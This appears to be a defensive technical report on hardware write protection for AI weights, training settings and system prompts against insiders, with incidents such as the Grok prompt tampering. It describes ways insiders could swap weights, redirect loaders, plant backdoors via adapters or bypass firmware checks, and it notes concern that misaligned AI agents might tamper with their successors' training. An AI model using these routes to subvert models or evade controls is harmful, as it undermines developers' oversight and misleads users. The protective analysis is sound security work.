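# Hardware write protection for AI model weights and training settings against insiders

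## What insiders can change, and the terms used

Hardware write protection for AI models uses trusted hardware to stop people inside an AI developer from changing a model without authorisation. The hardware may be a storage drive that blocks attempts to overwrite a file, a processor that starts only approved software, or a separate chip that holds the keys for checking approvals. Insiders already have accounts, badges and passwords that get them past ordinary access controls, and whoever administers those controls can usually change the rules. With hardware enforcement, the final decision about a change no longer depends on software that the same staff can reconfigure.

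At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, uses to answer users on the social network X. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model reads before each user's message. Changing a few lines of this text was enough to make Grok answer questions about streaming services, video games and baseball with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, as Newsday (2025) reported. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?", Grok raised the same subject. xAI said the change was an "unauthorized modification" that violated its internal policies, and reversed it.

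An insider might alter more than the system prompt. The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which together with its code determine its behaviour. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and later load one of them onto the machines that answer users. An insider could take an approved checkpoint, privately train it further so that it writes insecure code whenever a certain marker appears in its input, and replace the original with the result under the same file name.

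The training configuration comes before the trained weights. It consists of the files that determine a training run: the code version, the data list, the hyperparameters (settings such as how far each training step moves the weights), the reward definitions and the behaviour specification. Someone who edits a reward definition so that training favours answers flattering to one company builds that fault into the weights without touching the weight file.

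Safety settings are external controls that limit what a deployed model does. They include the system prompt, refusal rules, and the thresholds of classifiers, which are smaller models that score how dangerous requests or answers are. If a filter blocks everything that scores above 0.5, an insider can nearly switch it off by changing that number to 0.99.

These targets differ in size and in how often staff have legitimate reasons to change them. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, and the file should not change once the developer has released it. A threshold is a single number that engineers may adjust every week. Freezing something that never changes is fairly easy, but protection gets harder as the number of legitimate changes grows, because each one gives an insider an opportunity to tamper.

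### Integrity, and how to check it

Data has integrity if nobody has changed it without authorisation. Security engineers distinguish integrity from confidentiality, which means that nobody has disclosed the data, and from availability, which means that a system works when its users need it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argue that integrity has had the least attention of the three. Companies already pay for availability because outages cost revenue. For confidentiality, the research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework on securing model weights, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity.

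Keeping a file secret is different from preventing changes to it. The Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account over roughly a year, according to the prosecution's case in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. A jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison. That was a failure of confidentiality, but copying a file doesn't change the original. A company may also publish a system prompt for anyone to read and still need to stop its staff from rewriting it. Encryption is the usual way to keep files secret, but an administrator who cannot read an encrypted file may still be able to delete it or replace it with an older copy.

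The basic tool for detecting a change is the hash, a short value of fixed length that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns input of any size into 256 bits, which engineers usually write as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output. Some files must share a hash because there are more possible files than possible hashes, but nobody can find two such files in practice. Matching the hash of a given file would take on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts. An insider who prepares both an innocent file and a harmful one needs fewer attempts because any matching pair will do, but would still need about 2¹²⁸, far more than all existing computers could make.

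An administrator who replaces the weights can defeat a hash check if the reference hash is stored on the same server, by computing a hash of the new weights and replacing the reference with it.

Digital signatures deal with this. The signer generates a secret signing key and a mathematically related public key, from which nobody can feasibly work out the signing key. To approve a file *m*, the signer computes its hash H(*m*) and combines it with the signing key to produce a signature *s*. A device that receives *m* and *s* computes H(*m*) again and uses the public key to check *s* against that hash. The check succeeds only if *s* was made with the matching signing key and the file has not changed. Anyone can run this check, but only the holder of the signing key can produce a signature that passes it. The administrator can therefore still overwrite the file but cannot produce a valid signature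 for the new version.

An insider can get round this check by stealing or misusing the signing key, or by replacing the verification key on the device with their own, after which the device will accept whatever they sign. The verification key therefore doesn't need to be secret, but the device must prevent insiders from replacing it. Another risk is rollback, which means installing an older version that is validly signed but no longer approved. Its signature remains valid even if the developer withdrew that version because of a flaw.

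These checks depend on firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a hardware device. Drives, network cards and AI processors each have their own firmware, which runs beneath the operating system. A drive's firmware determines which data the drive returns when a server requests a file. Someone who rewrote it could make the drive return the approved weights to a checking program and different weights to the program that runs the model. Firmware therefore needs its own signature check, which an earlier component has to perform. The chain of checks begins with a root of trust, a hardware component that is assumed to behave correctly and on which all later checks depend.

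### The insiders

An insider is a person or software agent with legitimate access to the systems that hold or run the model. A control that stops one insider may be irrelevant to another, because they start from different places:

- The machine learning engineer writes training code, launches runs and saves checkpoints all day. Forbidding this person to write weights would end the work, so a control has to separate approved writes from other writes.
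- The system administrator has top-level rights on the servers and can replace or delete almost any file, turn off logging, or restart a machine with different software. Permissions inside the operating system hardly bind someone who can change them.
- The data-centre technician may have no password at all, but can remove a drive, exchange a network card, or connect equipment to a maintenance port and rewrite a device's firmware.
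- The cloud provider's operator works for the company that owns the machines a developer rents. This person may control the layer beneath the developer's own operating system, and the developer's vetting and internal rules do not apply to them.
- The holder of a signing key may have no access to any server. A file that this person signs will nonetheless pass every signature check, harmful or not.
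- The executive with override authority can order any of the others to act, or grant an exception to the rule that would have stopped them.
- The AI agent with staff-like access holds credentials for editing code or starting training runs, and many copies of it may be at work at once.

Banerjee and Aarne rate an integrity attack by an employee as moderately likely. They consider employees who are recruited by foreign intelligence services or motivated by ideology or personal grievances. The threat of prosecution deters some of them, but employees know the internal systems and the gaps in monitoring, so their attacks are more likely to succeed than an outsider's.

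They treat misaligned AI agents, systems with goals their developers did not intend, as a separate threat from employees. They worry that such an agent would tamper with its successor's training to pass on its goals. They judged that models at the time of writing probably could not do this, but might be able to in the near future. The agents' access is less speculative, because AI companies already use models to write code and many aim to automate AI research with them. For write protection, it makes little difference whether a person or a program acting under a staff account makes an unauthorised change.

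The report scrutinises executives in particular, partly because of motive. If a company suddenly had AI far more capable than before, its leaders might face unprecedented temptation, or pressure, to make the system serve them personally. A chief executive could use it to shape policy and public debate. The usual restraints are also weak, since senior leaders can often override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal reviews that ought to catch them. Banerjee and Aarne add that the line between an editorial standard and an enforced loyalty is already blurred in human organisations such as news networks. They also cite Theranos, the Volkswagen emissions fraud and Enron as precedents for concentrated power without accountability. Those cases make fraud at the top of a company plausible, but none of them involved tampering with an AI model,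 so they support the argument by analogy.

The same report warns against focusing only on senior staff. Junior researchers and engineers work directly with training pipelines, data and weights, and their actions attract less notice than an executive's. They may also be able to make a change alone, while an executive will often need one of them to carry it out.

### Sabotage, subversion and swap attacks

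Banerjee and Aarne classify attacks on integrity by what the attacker wants. In model sabotage, the attacker tries to make the model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or more wasteful of computing power. In model subversion, the attacker embeds behaviour that makes the model advance the attacker's interests.

Forms of subversion differ in how serious they are and how hard they are to find. A systematic political bias is the easiest to find, since it appears whenever an evaluator asks about the subject. A backdoor is harder to find because the harmful behaviour stays dormant until the model meets a particular trigger, which may never come up in testing. The most serious form in the long term, in their view, is a sophisticated secret loyalty, where the model works towards an attacker's goals across many situations without needing a trigger. They did not think current models were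 capable of that kind of independent scheming.

In a swap attack, which can serve either aim, the attacker replaces a legitimate component, such as a weight file or a system prompt, with a compromised one. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main way to corrupt a model. They rank most direct edits of the weights lower because crude edits are easy to notice. Setting weights to zero leaves a conspicuous pattern, and adding random noise sharply raises the model's measured error, which developers routinely record with each checkpoint. In a shorter essay on the same subject, Banerjee concedes that having the information to detect an attack is different from looking for one, and says he would not be surprised if hurried developers skipped the check.

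Swapping the weight file avoids these giveaways. The attacker trains the substitute separately, so it can be a complete, well-behaved model with nothing unusual in its weights. Banerjee points out that swapping also bypasses every defence of the training data, because the poisoned model did not come from the developer's training run. The report raises the same concern about system prompts, because a substituted prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the weights. A developer that protected only the weight file would miss this change.

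### Documented cases

The change to Grok in May 2025 was the second that year for which xAI blamed its own staff. In February, users noticed that Grok's system prompt, which they could read, contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that the company reverted it once people pointed it out. eWeek reported that he also said code reviewers had missed it.

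In May, xAI gave a different explanation, saying that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The difference matters for the design of a control, because a machine that rejects any prompt without the reviewers' signature would block someone who bypasses the review, but would not stop a bad line that the reviewers had read and approved.

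Both explanations come from xAI itself. In the passage that Gizmodo reproduced, the company did not identify who made the May change, while Newsday attributed it to an employee. xAI promised further checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and began to publish Grok's prompts on the software site GitHub. Outsiders can comment on the published prompts, but publication does not prove that Grok is using them. A more careful edit might have lasted longer. Golbeck thought that whoever made the change had also made a mistake, since the answer came up far more often than it was supposed to.

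Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that the Grok team traced Grok's replies with Nazi references in July 2025 to an update of upstream code on 7 July. The team did not describe the update as unauthorised, and write protection does not prevent approved changes that turn out badly.

The ByteDance case concerns training, and much of it is still in dispute. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for having "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). It then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about 1.1 million dollars. ByteDance alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was dissatisfied with how resources were allocated (TechNode, 2024). The company said the damage was confined to a research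 project in its commercialisation technology team.

The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and treated the matter as a breach of contract that did not amount to a crime, according to 杨 (2026), *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, a DoNews report that relays other Chinese media. ByteDance's appeal is pending. In a podcast interview in October 2026, Tian admitted that he had used a program written by GPT to stop or freeze a colleague's jobs. He said he did this about five times in some ten days, in retaliation because the colleague had been stopping other people's programs.

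凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) describes a document in which former colleagues dispute that version. They allege that two projects were disrupted for four months, including a video-generation model of strategic importance to the company. They also allege that the model Tian submitted for internal testing as his own project's work was PixArt, an open-source image generator. If that is true, this was a model swap, though it was meant to impress colleagues. The news site checked the backgrounds of the named witnesses, which is stronger evidence for the document's origin than for its individual claims. Tian had not responded to the document when the article was written.

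By Tian's own account, an intern could halt a colleague's training jobs several times before the company withdrew his access. A lock on finished weight files would not have prevented this, because he targeted running jobs. Banerjee and Aarne call interference with training infrastructure quite plausible but leave it outside the scope of their report.

A less famous case from Beijing ended in a criminal conviction. An algorithm engineer surnamed Wang worked in the short-drama department of a technology company. In July and August 2024, the company told staff to move their files off an old server cluster and said the department would lose its right to use it. Wang's login still worked, and on 3 September he used it to run a forced deletion, with the highest administrator rights, on a directory belonging to the games department. He then went home. When maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later,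 the deletion had removed 89 terabytes of data, including training material and models the company had developed itself, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026).

Wang maintained that he had thought the files were useless. Prosecutors concluded that he was clearing space to run an outsider's model on the company's machines. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months for damaging a computer information system and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan, and a higher court dismissed his appeal. Deletion harms availability as well as integrity, but the case is instructive because the software let a forgotten account delete another department's models. A drive locked in hardware would have blocked the same command from the same account, although a team cannot keep files locked while it is still working on them.

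Users caught the February change to Grok because they could read the prompt. Most of the other changes had obvious effects: a chatbot kept returning to one subject, jobs stopped, or files vanished. Someone who subverts a model more carefully leaves no such symptoms, and testing the finished model is a poor substitute for preventing the change. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a hidden loyalty into small open models and found that audits that examine only a model's responses mostly missed it.

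## Three kinds of write protection

Tests of a finished model can miss a well-hidden change, so developers have reason to control changes to the files. Engineers use "write protection" for three different ways of doing this. They rest on different assumptions, and an insider who cannot defeat one may easily get around another.

In write blocking, the storage device rejects every command that would change the protected data, whoever sends it. This works only if the device functions as designed and the insider cannot switch off the protection or replace the device.

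Tamper evidence lets an insider's change go through but leaves a trace, such as a log entry or a hash that no longer matches the file. It works only if the insider cannot erase or forge the record and somebody checks it in time to act.

With load blocking, the insider can also change the file, but a machine compares it with an approved reference and runs it only if they match. For this to work, the check must run every time, and the insider must not be able to alter the checking program or the reference.

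Tamper evidence and load blocking therefore both need some write blocking, to protect a log, a reference hash or a verification key. These are usually much smaller than a set of model weights.

### Chips that reject writes

Read-only memory (ROM) is the simplest form of write blocking. In mask ROM, the factory fixes every bit in the physical layout of the chip, and the finished chip has no circuit that could change it. Because firmware sometimes needs repairs, most computers keep it in flash memory, which software can rewrite. A write-protect line makes part of a flash chip behave like ROM while a certain pin receives the right electrical signal.

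Chromebooks, the laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, are a well-documented case. According to Chromium's *Write protection*, a guide from the open-source project behind ChromeOS, the flash chip has a small register of settings. Its Block Protect bits select the range of addresses to protect. Once software has set another bit in the register to 1 and the circuit board holds the write-protect pin at low voltage, the chip rejects the instruction that changes the register. The Block Protect bits are then frozen, and the chip rejects any write to the range they cover. Even an attacker with complete control of the operating system cannot alter the protected firmware, because the flash chip itself rejects the writes.

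The pin on its own protects nothing. It locks the software settings in place, according to *Firmware updates vs SPI write-protection*, a guide to flashrom, a tool for rewriting such chips. On some devices that start out with development signing keys, Google leaves the software setting off until the device has received its production keys, even though the pin is already active. Until then, someone who checked only the pin would wrongly conclude that the firmware was locked.

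To unlock a chip, someone has to release the pin and then clear the settings with a command. On older Chromebooks, a screw inside the case controls the pin. Newer models use a separate security chip, which Google can configure so that only the device's owner may lift the protection, although on some models opening the case and disconnecting the battery also lifts it. One signal from this chip protects several other chips, including the main firmware chip and the embedded controller's, so switching it off removes the protection from all of them, according to Chromium's *write protection*. The screw is also not reliable evidence of tampering, because a person can put it back after clearing the settings and the firmware will stay writable, as Chromium's *Firmware / EC write protection* points out.

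On an AI developer's servers, a line of this kind would stop a remote system administrator, however extensive their rights. It would do much less against a data-centre technician, who could release the pin, connect the chip to another device and rewrite it, or replace the chip. flashrom describes the last two as ways to repair a computer that no longer starts, but they would work equally well for an attacker.

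Chromium deliberately leaves the protection removable. The project holds that people who buy a laptop own it fully and should be free to install their own firmware, and Google's engineers also need to fix firmware during development. That reasoning suits a laptop with one owner, but in a data centre a company owns the machines, and the person who can open one and remove the protection is an employee or a contractor.

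### Write-once storage and object locks

Write-once storage accepts data from its user, but no one can change that data afterwards. On a recordable CD, for example, a laser permanently marks a layer of dye. But if the disc has space left, someone can add another session with a new directory that leaves out or replaces earlier files. The old data is still on the disc, but a computer that reads only the latest directory will not find it.

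Write-once storage that cloud providers offer as a software service has the same difficulty. Amazon's storage service S3 holds files as "objects" and can keep several versions of each. Amazon's manual page *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two ways of locking a version until a set date. In governance mode, users with a special permission can lift the lock. In compliance mode, no user can overwrite or delete the version or shorten the lock, not even the root user, who has the highest rights in the customer's account. Users with permission to set locks can still extend them. Deleting the version early requires deleting the whole account, which an insider could hardly do unnoticed.

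A fixed date is awkward for model weights, because a developer rarely knows on release day when it will withdraw the model. S3 therefore also offers an "event hold", which locks an object until someone releases the hold, and then for a further period set in advance. If a developer uses compliance mode with a 90-day period, an insider who releases the hold must wait 90 days before deleting the weights. According to AWS's *Object Lock considerations*, S3 publishes a notification when a user releases a hold, so colleagues would have time to respond. A "legal hold" has no end date, but any insider with the relevant permission can remove it at once.

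Object Lock depends on Amazon's software, not on any physical property of the disks. It restricts the customer's staff, but the customer has to trust Amazon's own operators. It also does not protect encryption keys, so an insider who deletes the key to an encrypted file may make the file unreadable without changing it.

A more serious gap is that the lock applies only to a particular version of an object. An insider can upload poisoned weights under the same name, and S3 will store them as a new version. A program that requests the file by name alone then receives the poisoned weights, although the approved version remains locked and unchanged. The insider could also put a compliance lock on the poisoned version for up to 100 years. The developer could then upload a corrected version under the same name but could not delete the poisoned one.

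Deletion works similarly. S3 rejects a request to permanently delete a specific locked version. But if the request gives only the object's name, S3 reports success and adds a "delete marker", which makes the object appear deleted in most respects. The marker has no write-once protection, so the developer can remove it and recover the weights. Until then, servers can't load the weights by name.

### Letting the change through

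Object locks can be combined with tamper evidence. Customers can use CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, to record changes to their data and lock settings, and can set alerts on those records. They can also schedule regular inventories that list each object and its lock. AWS warns that an inventory can take up to 48 hours to generate, and a substituted model could answer many users in that time. An altered file is much harder to notice than a missing one, and staff in the Beijing deletion case took 17 hours to notice the loss.

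The log needs protection too, or an administrator could delete the entry along with the file. Banerjee and Aarne include tamper-proof logging among the basic measures for securing AI infrastructure. S3 stores data in containers called buckets, and AWS does not allow a locked bucket to receive S3's own server access logs. A developer that wants those entries in write-once storage has to collect them elsewhere first, and an insider may be able to alter them before the developer copies them.

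Banerjee and Aarne consider checksums, such as hashes, the most promising defence against swapped weights. They suggest that developers sign each checkpoint and verify where it came from at every stage of development. Comparing a model's checksum with the expected value can provide either tamper evidence or load blocking. A server that only reports a mismatch keeps running the altered model until someone reads the report, while one that halts on a mismatch never runs it.

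When a Chromebook starts up, its protected firmware checks the next piece of software, normally by its signature, before the rest of the system runs. If somebody has altered the operating system on the disk, the laptop halts start-up and begins a recovery process. The disadvantage of load blocking is that it turns tampering into an outage. An insider who only wants to cause disruption can corrupt the weights, and the failed check will take the service offline. The developer therefore also needs an intact copy that the insider cannot reach.

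### Weights fixed in silicon

The most extreme form of write blocking builds the weights into the processor. The Toronto start-up Taalas announced such a chip, the HC1, in February 2026. The chip's purpose is speed and low cost, and any security benefit is a by-product. An ordinary AI processor keeps the weights in separate memory and moves them to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) reports that the HC1 instead holds them in mask ROM, where, according to the company, a single transistor can store four bits and carry out the multiplication that uses them. No command can rewrite these weights, whatever access rights the sender has.

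The HC1 contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights. On its product page, Taalas calls the chip a "Technology Demonstrator". Taalas expected its next generation to hold 20 billion weights per chip and said a few tens of chips would be enough for a model with trillions. The chip maker AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026 and plans to integrate the technology into its own AI accelerators, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*.

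A model's behaviour can still be changed when its weights are fixed. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, writes that users can configure the size of the context window, which is how much text the model can take into account at once. The chip also supports low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small sets of additional weights that modify a model without altering the original ones. The adapters are stored in SRAM, which is rewritable memory on the same chip.

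An adapter adds a correction to a layer's output. If the layer multiplies its input *x* by a fixed weight matrix *W*, the adapter supplies two small matrices, *A* and *B*, and the output becomes *Wx* + *ABx*. This has the same effect as replacing *W* with *W* + *AB*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. An adapter of rank 16, meaning that *A* has 16 columns and *B* has 16 rows, needs only about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Developers use adapters because such a small addition can retrain a model for a new task, and an insider could use one to train in a backdoor.

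Other designs have the same rewritable layer. *ROMA* (2025), a proposal for running language models on personal devices, puts the base model in ROM and the adapters in SRAM. *TOM* (2026), a design for similar devices, describes adapters as conceptually ideal for use with ROM because they leave the base weights untouched. The system prompt reaches the model as input text, so it is not built into the chip either, and a classifier that screens the answers can run on a different machine.

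The rewritable layer exists because replacing the fixed one is slow. To put a new model on the chip, Taalas changes two metal layers and has new chips made, which takes about two months from receiving the weights. Its vice president of products, Paresh Kharya, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as obtaining customised chips for it in reasonable volumes. By that ratio, each correction to the weights of a model that cost 1 billion dollars to train would require about 10 million dollars' worth of new chips. The expense and delay may be acceptable for a planned release, but a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw cannot wait two months. It would probably load a corrective adapter instead, and anyone who can do that can also load a harmful one.

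### Four cases

The table compares how the three kinds of protection work in the same events. Suppose a server loads its model from a file of approved weights, and a line in its start-up settings gives the file's location. The table assumes that each protection works as designed and covers only the weights.

| Event | Write blocking | Tamper evidence | Load blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider edits the protected file | The device rejects the edit | The edit succeeds but leaves a trace | The edit succeeds, but the server refuses to load the file |
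| An insider leaves the file intact and points the loader at another | The server runs the other file | The server runs the other file, and the record for the approved file shows no change | The server refuses an unapproved file but runs any other approved one |
| An insider deletes the file | The device rejects the deletion | The deletion succeeds but leaves a trace | The deletion succeeds, and the server has nothing to load |
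| Staff need to make a legitimate correction | The device rejects it until someone lifts the lock; otherwise staff store a new file and redirect the loader | The correction succeeds and leaves a trace, which someone has to match to an approval | The server loads the corrected file once someone has approved it |

In the redirected loader case, the insider copies a poisoned model to an unprotected drive and changes one line in the start-up settings so that the server loads the copy. The lock on the approved weights doesn't prevent this, because nobody tries to write to them. An auditor who later compared the locked file with its reference hash would find a match, even though the server was running the poisoned model.

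Even weights in silicon are open to this. The HC1 comes on a card that plugs into an ordinary server, and an insider who controls that server could send users' questions to a different model on other hardware. Taalas claims its chip answers nearly ten times faster than its competitors, so users might notice the slowdown, but speed is not a security check.

Load blocking does better here because the server checks whatever file it is about to use. But a simple check only confirms that someone approved the file, not that it is the right one for this server. A developer may have approved several models for different purposes, including a research version without the usual refusals. If an insider points a public server at that version, or rolls it back to an older release with a known flaw, the file will still pass the check.

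Making a file unalterable therefore protects it only if something also fixes which file the machine uses. A Chromebook's hardware does this by always running the protected firmware first when the laptop is switched on, so changing a file name on the disk cannot make the laptop start from other code. Model weights have no such fixed place, because a server finds them through a path, an object name or a version number that software can change. Requesting a locked S3 object by its version number instead of its name would prevent the substitution described above, but only if insiders cannot edit the version number in the server's settings.

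One solution is to store the hash of each server's correct weights, and the program that checks the weights against it, where insiders cannot write. A SHA-256 hash of a two-terabyte model is only 32 bytes. Anyone who can change the hash can change the model, so the hash needs at least as much protection as the weights.

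## Signed firmware and the keys that verify it

A server that compares its weights with a protected hash still depends on the program that makes the comparison. An administrator could replace that program with one that accepts every file, without changing the hash. The operating system could check the program first, but the administrator can also change the operating system and perhaps the firmware beneath it. Chip designers therefore build the first check into the hardware. The processor starts with code that nobody can rewrite, and each later program must pass a check before it runs.

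### A secure start-up, step by step

Engineers call this secure boot or verified boot. Products differ in the details, but a typical device goes through these steps:

1. When the power comes on, circuits force the processor to begin at a fixed address in the boot ROM, a small program that the factory built into the chip.
2. The boot ROM reads the verification key from inside the chip. Some chips hold only a hash of the key. In that case, the boot ROM loads the key itself from ordinary flash memory, hashes it, and halts if the two hashes differ.
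3. The boot ROM copies the first stage of the firmware, with its signature, from flash into memory inside the chip.
4. It hashes this copy and uses the verification key to check the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the processor runs the first stage. Otherwise, the device halts or tries a backup copy.
6. The first stage checks the second in the same way, often with another key contained in its own signed code, and so on up to the operating system.

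This sequence is a chain of trust. Its root of trust consists of the boot ROM, the verification key and the circuits that force the processor to start from the boot ROM. No earlier component checks these parts. A mistake in the boot ROM affects every chip of that design and no update can correct it, so designers keep the boot ROM small.

If a network card checks signatures only at start-up, a system administrator can overwrite its firmware, but the card will not run the altered version when it next starts. This is load blocking, and the verification key is the reference that insiders cannot rewrite. The card does not repeat the check until the server restarts, which may be months later.

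A flaw in one stage undoes all the checks after it. If an insider can make the second stage skip its check, they can run any code as the third stage, even though the boot ROM and the first stage worked as designed. Even when every check works, secure boot cannot guarantee that signed firmware is free of vulnerabilities or that its maker has not since revoked it, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues point out in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

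### Isolating the verification key

The danger to a verification key is that someone will replace it, not read it, so isolating the key means storing it where the device's software can use it but cannot change it.

The verification key can be stored in a bank of fuses, tiny circuit elements that a manufacturer can permanently switch, or "burn", from 0 to 1 after making the chip. Fuses take up space, so designers usually store a hash of the key, which needs only 256 fuses for a 3,072-bit key. An insider who found a way to burn more fuses still couldn't turn ones back into zeros. About half the bits of a hash are ones, so the insider would need a key whose hash has ones in the same 128 or so places. Finding one would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Burning fuses at random is much easier and would leave the device unable to accept any firmware, so manufacturers normally add a final fuse that locks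 the bank against further changes.

Fuses are vulnerable until they're programmed. If a server arrives with blank fuses, an insider who gets to it first can burn in the hash of their own key, and the hardware will then prevent the company from replacing that hash.

Read-only memory avoids this problem because the key is part of the chip's layout from the start. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025), a new Titan, a security chip that Google designed for its data centres, uses a public key in its mask ROM to check the firmware that sets it up in the factory. However, every chip from the same design contains the same key, so if the matching signing key leaks, the owner can replace the verification key only by replacing the chips. A design with fuses can hold several hashes and reserve extra fuses for cancelling one of them.

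A third option is to keep the key in a separate security chip, in memory that the main processor cannot write to directly. Such a chip can accept a new key by signed command and protect components whose makers provided no secure boot. But it communicates with those components over wires that a data-centre technician can reach. Google Cloud warns that a device inserted into these wires can defeat standard installations of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a common type of security chip. Google's newer machines address this with integrated roots of trust.

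Firmware security also involves two kinds of private key. The maker uses its signing key to approve firmware, and each device uses its own attestation key to sign reports about what it is running. The table shows what an insider could do with each kind.

| Key | Secret? | Where it is | What an insider could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification key | No | In the device, where software cannot change it | Replace it, so that the device accepts the insider's firmware |
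| Signing key | Yes | With the firmware's maker, ideally offline | Misuse it, so that every device with the matching verification key accepts the insider's firmware |
| Attestation key | Yes | In one device | Copy it, so that a fake or altered device passes for the real one |

Google keeps the signing key for Titan's firmware in an offline hardware module that only a quorum of people can operate, so no key holder can sign bad firmware alone.

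### Recording what ran

Verified boot runs only code that has a valid signature. Measured boot records a hash of each program, called a measurement, before the program runs, whether or not anyone has approved it. Many devices use both.

Code must not be able to erase the record that it ran. Suppose the device has a register *R* that starts at zero. Before running stage *i*, the device replaces *R* with H(*R* ‖ H(*codeᵢ*)), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software can add measurements this way, but only a restart resets the register to zero. If an insider alters the second stage, the first stage adds the altered code's hash before that code runs. The altered code can add more measurements, but to return *R* to the approved value, it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash, which is infeasible.

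For attestation, a program called the verifier sends the device a random number. The device uses its attestation key to sign a report containing this number and its measurements, then sends the report to the verifier, which compares the measurements with approved values. Without the random number, an insider could record a good report, change the firmware and keep sending the old report.

Titan and NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI processor, tie the attestation key to the firmware. The device derives the key from a secret in its fuses and a measurement of its firmware. Altered firmware therefore produces a different key, whose signatures do not match the device's certificate. Savagaonkar and Porter (2017) explain in *Titan in depth* that this also lets Google issue new certificates that only repaired chips can use after it fixes a flaw in Titan's firmware.

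The verifier also needs evidence that an attestation key belongs to a genuine device. Google Cloud says it guards against insiders at the factory where Titan chips get their identities by fully automating the process and keeping people out of the room. Each chip generates its own random secret and burns it into its fuses. A factory device registers the chip's public key without having access to the secret. The device holds its own signing key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, so anyone who carried the device out of the building would not have the key.

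According to Gu, Valdez and colleagues in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an attestation report from the H100 contains up to 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The verifier first checks a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key to NVIDIA. Most of this chain comes from the GPU's driver, which an insider may have compromised. The verifier therefore uses its own copy of the last certificate, because if it accepted the driver's copy, it could end up checking the chain against an insider's key. It then compares the records with reference values from NVIDIA, and the GPU fails verification if any record differs.

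A failed check has consequences only if something depends on its result. Google grants or revokes a machine's access to resources on its network depending on whether the machine's software passes verification. NVIDIA describes a system that releases secrets, such as the key for decrypting a model, only after attestation succeeds. It also matters who controls the verifier. NVIDIA's can run inside the customer's virtual machine, where the user decides whether to set the GPU to "ready" after the check. If the customer is an AI developer, its system administrator may control that virtual machine and could skip the check. Keeping the decryption key in a separate service that the administrator cannot change would solve this problem.

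Some authors use the terms "measured boot" and "secure boot" loosely. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), which presents a security design for Huawei's AI processors, states that measured boot ensures that the processor starts with firmware signed by the manufacturer. Measured boot alone cannot do that, because it records unsigned firmware but still lets it run. The paper compares 14 security designs for AI processors and similar hardware, including its own. It lists 11 as having secure boot, but only five of those also have a hardware root of trust and remote attestation of the device.

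### Rollback and one-way counters

A signature check alone does not stop rollback, so the maker also includes a security version number *v* in the signed data, where any change to it would invalidate the signature. The device stores the lowest number it will accept, *m*, and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid and *v* ≥ *m*. After a successful update, the device can raise *m* to the new number. The hardware must ensure that *m* never falls. A simple way to do this is to store *m* as the number of burnt fuses in a row, so 32 fuses allow 32 increases over the life of the device. Makers therefore usually raise the security version only when they fix a vulnerability, and number ordinary releases separately.

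Titan's firmware carries a security version number, which Google raises when an update fixes a vulnerability. Google Cloud emphasises attestation, which means the chip can prove its security version to the rest of the network, even if earlier firmware was vulnerable. Other systems can then withhold credentials from a chip with old firmware. This works well for machines that are useless without network access, but a device that has to stay safe on its own needs a counter that stops old firmware from running.

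If an operator raises the minimum version counter and the new version turns out to be faulty, the device cannot go back to the one that worked. An insider who could raise the counter at will could set it above every existing version, leaving the device with no version it will run. If the operator never raises the counter, every old version remains usable. Some makers therefore wait to raise it until a new version has run successfully on many machines, but old versions remain a danger in the meantime.

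### Security chips between the processor and its firmware

Titan protects other chips by sitting between them and the flash memory that holds their firmware. The protected chip might be a server's main processor, its management controller or an AI accelerator. When the power comes on, Titan holds this chip in reset so it can't run anything. Titan then tests its own memory, and its boot ROM checks the signature on Titan's own firmware. This firmware checks the protected chip's firmware and blocks access to the flash until the check is finished. Titan releases the protected chip only after this check. Savagaonkar and Porter call the result first-instruction integrity, because Google knows what code the machine has run since its first instruction.

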